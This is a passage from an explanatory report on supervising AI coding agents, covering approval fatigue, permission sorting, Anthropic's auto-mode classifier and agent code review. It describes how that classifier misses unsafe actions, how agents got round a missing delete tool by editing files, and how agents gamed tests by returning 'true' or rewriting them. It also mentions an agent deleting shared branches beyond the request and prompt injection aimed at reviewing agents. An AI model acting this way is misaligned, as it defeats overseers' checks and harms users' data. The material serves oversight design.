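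People had found nineteen faults, but relatively few had looked by then. Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of it in his own installation (Willison, 2026). Otherwise, on 19 July the Rust version was available only in Bun's preview channel. Against these faults, Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

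The Bun example shows that one person can supervise far more agent work than the fan-out estimate suggests when the correct result exists in advance and a machine can check most of it. Translations and upgrades often meet these conditions, but new features usually don't. For the hotel's arrival-time field, no old program calculated the correct charge for a guest arriving after midnight.

### What to do when the queue grows

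A reviewer who can check 10 changes a day but receives 16 cannot check them all properly. If the organisation does not decide how to handle the excess, the reviewer will probably resort to skimming. Organisations have five main options, and most will need more than one.

A team can limit unfinished work, for example by letting each agent have only two changes awaiting review. Agents then sit idle while the queue is full, but any further changes would only have waited, and the longer a change waits, the more likely it is to conflict with newer code. This limit is probably the best first step because it needs no new staff and does not weaken the checks. However, features arrive later than the agents could have written them, which managers who have just paid for agents may find hard to accept.

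Smaller changes are easier to understand, but splitting changes up shortens the review queue only if the review time per change falls faster than the number of changes rises. Splitting 16 changes into 32 halves saves no time if each half takes half as long to review, and it adds time if the reviewer has to recall the background for each one. Reviewers can also miss a fault that arises only when two pieces are combined, because each piece looks fine separately.

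Sorting by risk reserves careful review for changes that could do serious harm, such as those that affect payments or guests' personal data. If 6 of the 16 changes go through on automated checks alone, the remaining 10 still fill the reviewer's capacity. If 8 go through, the average time drops back to half a day. Some changes will be in the wrong group, though, because a harmless-looking edit to shared code can alter prices. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

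Automating checks can increase capacity by much more than the other options, as Bun shows, but somebody has to write the tests and keep them up to date. Automation also tends to lead to more agent work, so the queue may come back.

Adding reviewers is the most obvious remedy, but it is slow. A second reviewer of equal ability would raise capacity to 20 changes a day only after learning the system well enough to notice what is missing from a change. It also costs another salary for every 10 changes a day that the agents add. The company in He and colleagues' study expanded its pool of reviewers by half while the work tripled.

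### Signs that a supervisor is overloaded

A long queue is an obvious warning, but shorter delays can mean that people are checking less, as happened at that same company. An organisation therefore has to look at the depth of review along with its speed. Some signs are visible in ordinary records:

- The oldest unreviewed change gets older each week.
- Approvals rise while the number of reviews with comments stays level.
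- People approve large changes within a minute or two, or in batches at the end of the day.
- Agents stand idle for long periods because nobody has answered their questions.
- More of the work happens at night. At the company with the doubling target, activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total.

One way to check whether a supervisor has too many agents is to ask her what each one is doing and what would make her stop it. If she cannot answer without looking it up, she has too many, even if every change they have made so far has been fine.

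Asking supervisors about their concentration and fatigue will probably reveal more than asking whether they feel productive. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports on surveys of professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, with 95 people answering both. Most reported spending less time writing code, and the paper describes a growing category of "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing AI, judging its output and correcting it. The engineers remained positive about their productivity, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate without interruption and the mental effort it took. The findings are self-reported and predate most of today's agents.

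A modest reduction in new work will not clear a backlog quickly. If 120 changes are waiting for a reviewer who can check 10 a day, cutting the agents' output from 16 changes a day to 8 shrinks the backlog by only 2 a day, so she needs 60 working days to catch up. She needs 12 if the agents stop submitting changes.

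## Choosing which actions a person must approve first

A supervisor's load also depends on how often the agent has to stop and ask permission. An organisation can have a person approve every action, only certain categories of action, or only the result once the agent has finished, or it can use an automated check instead.

### Four ways to give permission

Requiring a person to approve every action leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see one harmless request after another stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about these requests. Of the 107 who answered, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds rather defeats the purpose of a faster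 tool.

Requiring approval only for certain categories of action reduces the number of requests a person must review. On the scientific computing platform that *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits a job or writes a file outside those folders, because such a file might hold the agent's own permission settings.

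Grouping actions into categories saves effort only if someone decides in advance whether to allow each category. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. For people who had first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, the share was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

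It is unclear why they approved so many. Some of them joined the study later, without random assignment, and not every excessive action was harmful. Even among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the result is a reason to avoid a policy that consists mostly of "ask". An organisation that sorts actions into categories should set most categories to "allow" or "never".

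An automated check, usually a second AI model, can examine every action without fatigue. It achieves less if it only refers doubtful actions to a person who approves them anyway. In another of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Leaving all approval until the end works well when the agent can affect only a disposable copy, as with the hotel's agent and its made-up guest data, because the worst outcome is wasted work. On a machine with real files, the agent may already have done damage by the time anybody looks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 80 of them to users who had let actions run without approval.

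Many teams will want a mixture of approaches. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks for approval of its plan at the start and its pull request at the end, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). These two approvals don't settle how to handle risky actions in between.

### A procedure for sorting actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The system then applies its rules in a fixed order. It blocks forbidden actions, lets harmless ones through, and sends whatever remains to a person. Two further questions help with cases that reversibility and damage do not settle, which makes four in all:

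1. Can someone undo the action? What matters is the effect, and the command may be misleading. Restoring a deleted database from last night's backup recovers most of the records but loses today's bookings.
2. How large is its blast radius? A mistake in the agent's own copy of the code harms nobody else, while a mistake in the live booking form reaches every guest.
3. Does anything leave the organisation? Nobody can reliably recall an email or a published file.
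4. Did the user ask for this action, or only for a result that the agent thinks it will achieve?

The last question causes the most trouble. In one case from Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

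If all four answers are reassuring, the agent can go ahead. If an action affects other people, is hard to undo or goes beyond the request, a person should approve it, either when it comes up or in advance as a tested procedure. The organisation should block any action that would permanently destroy live data, or send private data outside without being asked to. If such an action is necessary, a person can carry it out.

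| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Leaves the organisation? | Did the user ask? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the booking form in the agent's own copy | Yes, from the saved version | One copy | No | Yes | Let it run |
| Restart the live booking service | Mostly, but some guests may lose a half-finished booking | Everyone booking at that moment | No | Sometimes | Ask, unless an approved procedure covers it |
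| Delete old branches from the shared server | Only if somebody kept a copy | Every developer who uses them | No | Vaguely | Ask, with a list of the branches |
| Release the new form to production | Yes, by rollback, but faulty bookings remain | Every guest | Guests see it, but no private data leaves | Yes | A release manager approves |
| Post an error log on a public website to get help | No | Every guest named in the log | Yes | No | Block |
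| Delete the live guest database | Only back to the last backup | Every guest and every hotel | No | Almost never | Block |

A company with good backups or an unusually fragile booking system might reasonably decide differently. Organisations can also move an action to a lower category by making it reversible. For example, saving a copy of the old branches for 30 days would remove most of the reason to ask for approval.

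An action's name is a poor guide to its category. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. Because the command takes its instructions from a file in the project, it deletes only the temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

Even editing a file can be dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to delete outdated stored items. When the usual deletion tool was missing, the agents edited the file that listed the items, which had the same effect. Agents should therefore be allowed to edit ordinary code in a separate copy without approval, but not files that a live system reads, the pipeline's rules or their own permissions.

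### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated check

Companies sell automated checks as an alternative to having a person approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, compares people's decisions with those of one such check, called auto mode. Auto mode uses a classifier, an AI model that sorts proposed actions into ones to allow and ones to block.

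A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

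The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference in this test. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so together they would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

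Readers have good reasons to be cautious about the result. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer. The testers were not working on their own code, and people whose own data is at risk have more reason to read a prompt. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the same experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was watching, which should have made them more careful.

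Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model judged the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

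No independent team appears to have repeated the tester experiment. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Two smaller studies suggest that people can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke a user's instructions.

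But participants in both studies had few requests to review, and between two-fifths and half of those were bad. A supervisor who might see one dangerous action in a month has far less reason to stay alert. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what happens in the middle of a long working day, although nobody has measured that directly.

The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice matters more now that auto mode is the default. Auto mode became the starting setting on most individual and team plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. An organisation that wants a person to approve high-stakes changes has to set this up.

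### Where to ask

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refused all the dangerous requests and no others would approve 99.9%. Rejecting a plan also does not necessarily mean that the user found a danger, since people reject plans simply because they want something else.

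Still, the difference suggests that people think about the plans they are asked to approve. A supervisor reviews a plan once, before there is any work to defend, and usually has an opinion about what it covers. The reservations manager could see at once that nobody had asked for a new confirmation email. She would have learned much less from a request to approve a command containing three abbreviations.

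Supervisors should therefore approve the plan, and then only the few actions that the sorting procedure marks as needing a person's approval. Approving a plan should not authorize every later action, because an agent can depart from its plan.

Asking for approval less often will not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh at the start of the session. Fatigue may explain why their catch rate then fell from 17% to 5%. Either the request has to include a better explanation of the danger, or something other than a person has to block the command.

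Asking people for approval too often can also lead them to skip it altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a classifier that checks some of Claude Code's actions. Actions that only read information skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project folder, because a developer can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier examines everything else, including web requests, changes outside the folder and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

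The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also removes the results of earlier actions, mainly so that text the agent has read cannot influence the decision. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

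The classifier checks each action against more than 20 rules, covering actions such as permanently deleting data, sending internal data outside, disabling logging and releasing software to production. Customers can add rules and list the systems they trust. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its strict instructions, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to act.

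The decision has two stages. The first is fast and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It wrongly blocks 8.5% of safe actions. Every action it blocks goes to a slower second stage, in which the model reasons about the same information before deciding. This reduces the share of safe actions blocked to 0.4%, but the second stage also allows some harmful actions that the first stage blocked, so the *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions let through, rises from 6.6% to 17%.

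When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the session ends.

The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Those cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

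In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier might treat that as consent to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

Ji and colleagues tested this weakness independently in spring 2026. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old material, in settings where permitted and forbidden targets looked much alike. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 of them (81%) went ahead. Some were file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

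Ji and colleagues stress that these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. But the test probably still shows where the check is least reliable. More specific wording didn't clearly help, so a supervisor shouldn't expect careful phrasing to solve the problem. The classifier has to infer which job the user meant, but the user already knows, so this is a good question to put to a person.

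### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose that the hotel company's agents take 10,000 actions and that 10 of them are dangerous. Both numbers are assumptions. With the rates above, the results would be roughly these:

| Who decides | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 8.6 | Unknown |
| The classifier, both stages | 1.1 to 1.7 | 40 |
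| The classifier's fast stage alone | 0.7 | 850 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table shows only rough proportions. The person's 8.6 and the classifier's 1.1 come from the planted commands, the 1.7 from the 52 real cases, and the 40 from Anthropic staff's ordinary work. Based on the interval for those 52 cases, the classifier could miss between 0.9 and 3.

People would also take much longer. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about 16 seconds to decide on a conventional request. At that speed, one person would need about 45 hours to review 10,000 requests.

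A blocked action goes back to the agent first because of the 40 false alarms. The classifier would stop about 48 actions in all, and roughly five in six would be safe. If the supervisor were asked about every one, she would soon learn that the answer is nearly always yes. When the action goes back to the agent instead, a false alarm usually means only one more attempt.

The classifier clearly does better in this example, but its average miss rate doesn't show how much harm a single miss could do. A missed edit to a test file would matter little compared with a missed deletion of the guest database, which would be a disaster for the company even if the classifier missed nothing else. Stopping the actions marked "block" in the sorting table should therefore not depend on the classifier at all. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no credential (a key, token or password that lets its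 holder act on a system) for the guest database.

### What an approval request should contain

Some actions will still need a person's approval, and the information in the request greatly affects their decision. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wanted the agent to send an auditor only invoice totals, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient, but the agent had earlier copied the full invoice records into that file.

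Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

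Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the estimate ranges from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. People took twice as long to decide on the better requests as on the short description, so the better requests are practical only if there are few of them.

A usable request names the exact target, the effect, whether anyone can undo it, the reason, and what will happen if the person refuses. Suppose that the hotel's agent, while adding the arrival-time field, wants to remove an older column of notes from the live database. A conventional prompt might show only "ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN late_note" and two buttons. A better one would read:

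> The agent requests approval to delete the column "late_note" from the live bookings database. This would erase notes that reception staff typed on 2,318 bookings, including 41 for guests who have not arrived yet. The only way to recover them is from last night's backup, which does not contain today's bookings. The agent's reason is that the new arrival-time field replaces these notes. You asked it to add a field and did not mention deleting one. If you refuse, the notes stay in the database and the new field will still work.

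The reservations manager can answer this without knowing any database commands. She knows that 41 guests are expecting somebody to have read those notes.

The facts in an approval request should come from the system's records wherever possible. The supervisor should not have to rely on the agent's account, just as in code review. In the example, only the reason comes from the agent.

A system can get reliable facts by running the command in a disposable copy first and reporting what changed. Wu and colleagues built such a system with an AI model as the approver. They tested it on commands that hid damage inside an ordinary-looking tool, and on harmless commands that looked identical. The model wrongly blocked 62% of the harmless tasks when it could only predict the effects, but 1% when it saw them. Even then, about 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Seeing the effects would probably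 help a person similarly, though the study did not test that. The method cannot preview actions with effects outside the copy, such as sending an email.

The person also needs a way to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. The manager might mean "do not delete this column today" or "never delete anything that reception staff have typed", and an agent that receives only "no" may try the next column. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just have been tired.

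An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent then changes the target, the system should request approval again. If nobody answers, the notes should stay where they are.

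## Who or what should check the code

Approving an agent's actions one by one can stop it from doing damage while it works, but the pull request it produces still needs review. An AI model can now do that review too. Whether it should replace the human reviewer depends on what a team wants from review.

### The purposes of code review

Teams review code to find faults, keep to common standards, spread knowledge of the system, and make someone besides the author answerable for each change. Human review had a mixed record of achieving these goals long before agents began writing code.

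Human code review found the most faults when it was slow and formal. In the 1970s, IBM inspected code in several stages, from planning and preparation to follow-up. On one system, these inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) found 8, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Today, a colleague usually just reads the pull request and comments. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two studies of this lighter review at Microsoft, where reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the author's intent, and rarely caught deep logic errors. Only about 1% of review comments address security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024).

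Review has done better at raising standards and spreading knowledge. After four months of compulsory review, the team in *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) wrote cleaner code, partly because programmers remembered that other people would see it. Agents presumably lack this motive. Reviewers also got to know code from other projects, and one review led to a lasting mentorship.

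Accountability is harder to measure. A review records who approved the code, but a reviewer who approves without reading has vouched for code they don't understand.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that agents can find faults, keep code to common standards and spread knowledge more cheaply than people. They can trace how data moves through a program, check every change at any hour, enforce naming conventions, and explain each change to the rest of the team. He does not list accountability as a goal of review.

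He also thinks that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that nobody could find by reading them. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass, so the review becomes a formality. People also cannot keep pace, as the growing review queues at companies that use agents suggest. He would let an independent agent approve most changes and call in a person only when it is unsure or the risk is high.

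His proposal is milder than his title suggests, because he keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. The dispute is therefore about routine features, bug fixes and updates, which make up most of what a team merges.

The paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The best agents solved under 2% of these problems at first and more than 70% by late 2025. But in SWE-bench the agent receives a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described.

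In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned some of the same problems into review tasks. They traced each fault to the pull request that introduced it and asked agents to review that pull request. The best agents found about a third of the faults. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges an agent reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore badly overestimate how many faults it finds. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide what merges.

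### Agents and people on the same changes

Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave agents 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code merged, and people found the other half only afterwards. The agents did not know there was a bug to find. A bug counted as caught if it was among an agent's first five findings.

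| Reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| People and Opus 5 together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The 50% for people results from how the researchers chose the bugs and doesn't measure human ability. Opus 5 caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed a fifth of those they had caught. On this sample, a team would have caught more bugs by replacing human reviewers with Opus 5, and more still by using both.

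The gap between this result and the one-third in CR-Bench-v2 probably comes mostly from newer models. Both groups tested the older GPT-5 mini, which found about 33% of the bugs that had escaped review in Yang and colleagues' set and about 34% in the other.

The newer result is less favourable to agents than it looks. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and the benchmark does not measure how many were false alarms. On private code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so finding a bug there more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix an earlier bug.

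People and agents tend to notice different things. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, people were better at finding code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. Agents do worst when the review depends on knowledge that developers haven't written down. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three agents reviewed changes to the standing instruction files that teams write for their coding agents, and raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised.

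The 82.1% for people and agents together also holds only if neither affects the other. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the experts' attention, so that they found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A person who works alongside an agent reviewer should probably read the code before seeing the agent's findings.

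### Shared blind spots and the proposed remedies

Even if agent reviewers catch a high share of mistakes, there are three objections to removing people from code review. The first is that an agent reviewer may have the same blind spots as the code's author. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it will probably overlook the same mistakes both times.

Tests can repeat a misunderstanding in the same way. Suppose the hotel must charge a city tax for guests aged 16 and over, but the request says "guests over 16". The agent exempts 16-year-olds and writes a test to check that they pay nothing. The test passes, and an agent reviewer that reads the same request sees no problem.

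Finally, someone has to understand the system when it fails. If the booking form breaks and the agent can't repair it, people who have never read the form's code have to learn it during the outage. The students who could barely recognise code an agent had written for them would struggle to do this.

Monperrus accepts that models may share blind spots, and proposes using several independent reviewers, perhaps built on different models, and merging code only if they all agree. This is better than one model checking itself, which was the usual arrangement until recently. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 conversations up to November 2025 in which an agent reviewed an agent's code. In 94% of them, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

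More reviewers seem to help only moderately. On a benchmark of issues that human reviewers had raised, single tools found 20% to 32%, and four tools together found 41.5%. Yang and colleagues improved bug detection by 4.7% by using multiple agents, at 5.55 times the cost. Instructing one agent to explore more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. When they replaced another model with Opus 5, they found regressions of at most 1.2%, which suggests that the other models caught little that Opus 5 missed.

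Requiring every reviewer to agree also adds false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, and do so independently, together they will hold up 27% of good changes, which somebody then has to look at.

Monperrus's other remedy is to train reviewers to report how sure they are and to abstain when they don't know. This would help when an agent has doubts, but an agent cannot report doubts about a fault it has not noticed. Yang and colleagues saw agents believe misleading descriptions and comments in the code, and an agent misled this way may be quite confident. Agents are good at ranking the faults they find, since 89% of the correct findings were among the first three, but the lack of findings in the rest of the code is much weaker evidence that the rest is sound.

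Neither remedy solves the city tax problem, because several models can all treat the same mistaken request as correct. To maintain understanding, Monperrus suggests agent-written explanations, along with pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to start. That could work, but only if a team sets aside time for it, which may offset some of the review time he hopes to save.

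He also points out that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code, a weakness that human reviewers don't have. He acknowledges that no defence fully solves this.

### What happened to agent code after it merged

Agents' merged code needs repair more often than people's, which suggests that it needs more checking. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that later pull requests repaired 3.68% of agents' merged changes within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is real but small in absolute terms, at about 13 extra repairs per thousand merged changes. The agent that made the change also opened the repair in about 70% of cases.

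Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found larger differences between agents than between agents and people. Over 90 days, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) followed 11.5% of people's merged changes, compared with 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Three other agents had rates close to the human one.

The two studies seem to disagree about Codex, which had the highest repair rate of the five agents in the first and the lowest revert rate in the second. Both could be right, because a team can repair a change without undoing it. But the revert measure is rough. Kraishan searched for revert messages in later changes to the same file, and those reverts may have undone something else. Thousands of the Codex changes also came from projects outside the human sample. I put more weight on the comparison within the same projects, though both studies cover agents from December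 2024 to July 2025, and those agents are now old.

Most of these changes had little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. People may have looked at some of the rest without leaving a comment. None of these studies runs the most informative experiment, which would compare similar agent changes with and without human review.

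### Teams that merge without human review

Two companies have described going further than Monperrus recommends. Both accounts are the companies' own, and neither gives a defect rate.

The security software company StrongDM set up a three-person team in July 2025. Under the team's rules, described in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must not write or review code. The team soon found that agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code.

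The team therefore replaced ordinary tests with scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase, where the coding agents do not see them. A model judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real ones. This is a serious answer to the problem of agents marking their own work, although a model still judges the results. It is also expensive, as McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use alone.

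*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that began in late August 2025. Three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which people could review but did not have to. Agents reviewed one another's work until all the agent reviewers approved it. Automatic rules prevented each part of the system from depending on parts it should not use.

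The agents copied bad patterns as readily as good ones. For a time, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up after them. It then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents search for violations and propose repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team does not know whether the design will stay coherent over years.

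He also explains why the team rarely held up a merge: mistakes were easy to correct, while waiting slowed the work. That was plausible for a product with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. It would be a poor argument for a hotel's payment system, where mistakes would harm guests before anyone corrected them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection to StrongDM's approach, that it upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, which is a problem even if the code is good.

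### Evidence that can replace reading

Both teams replaced reading with other evidence that the software works. Four kinds of evidence can do this, and each leaves something unchecked.

*Tests fixed before the agent starts* show that the software gives the right result in the cases somebody chose. They are much more useful if the agent cannot edit them, and more useful still if it cannot see them, because it then cannot write code that handles only those cases. But they do not cover cases that nobody thought of, and their accuracy depends on how well their author understands what the software should do. For the city tax, someone who knows the tax rule should write the expected amounts without relying on the request.

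*Comparison with an existing program* means giving the old and new versions the same input and looking for differences in their output. The hotel could run last year's bookings through both and list every price that changed. This catches accidental changes very well and was much of the reason one engineer could supervise the translation of Bun. It cannot show whether the old program was right or what a new feature should do.

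*Generated inputs* cover cases that people overlook. A program invents thousands of bookings, including absurd ones, and checks that each obeys a general rule, such as "adding an arrival time never changes the price." If 3,000 random bookings pass, the hotel can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 bookings produced the same way would fail. That estimate doesn't apply to bookings the generator never produces, such as those for guests arriving after midnight. The method also needs a rule that a machine can check, so it can't test whether the page is easy to use.

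*Formal proof* is the strongest of the four. It is a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. An agent may write the proof, because the checker will reject a false one. A person still has to read the specification. If it wrongly exempts 16-year-olds from tax, the proof will establish that the software never charges them tax. A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the code, such as the database and the card company's system. Writing a precise specification is a lot of work, so proof makes most sense for small pieces of code that must not fail.

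None of this evidence spreads knowledge of the code or makes anyone answerable for it. A team that stops reading code has to arrange for both in other ways, perhaps by naming an owner for each part of the system and having that person explain it to a colleague now and then.

### A rule for assigning changes

The evidence supports dropping compulsory human review for some changes but not for all routine ones. A team could use the first row of this table that fits:

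| Who or what decides | When |
|---|---|
| A specialist | A fault could let an intruder in, expose private data, or lose data or money for good |
| One person who knows the subject | The right result depends on knowledge the agent may not have, or the change alters the tests or approval rules |
| Automated checks alone | Existing checks that the agent cannot edit cover everything the change is likely to affect |
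| An agent reviewer, along with the automated checks | Anything else, with a person looking at whatever the agent questions and at a random sample of what it approves |

The agent reviewer should also read changes in the first two rows, since it may catch severe bugs that people miss. Before relying on it, the team should test it on past bugs from the team's own code, because results on public code may not apply there.

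In a *dependency update*, the hotel might move to a new version of the outside library that draws the calendar on its booking form. If existing tests cover choosing dates and the prices stay the same, automated checks are enough to approve or reject the update. Those tests would not reveal malicious code hidden in the new version, so the checks should include a search for known security problems and a wait of a few days in case others discover one. An agent reviewer should not be the only safeguard, because the library's author could have planted instructions for it in the update. If the library handled passwords or card numbers, a specialist would review the update.

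The city tax is a *payment rule*, and one person should decide. The best person is probably the hotel's accountant, who doesn't need to read code. Before the agent starts, she works out the correct tax for a dozen bookings, including one with a 16-year-old guest. Afterwards, she checks the list of last year's bookings whose totals differ in the new version. If the list includes a booking with no taxable guests, something is wrong. The agent reviewer reads the code, and a developer looks into anything it flags.

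A change to login code needs review by a security specialist, even if it is only three lines long. Tests can show that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, but an attacker will try something the tests leave out. An ordinary colleague's approval adds little because reviewers rarely discuss security. The specialist should read the change before looking at the agent's findings. If no specialist is available, the change should wait.

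## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

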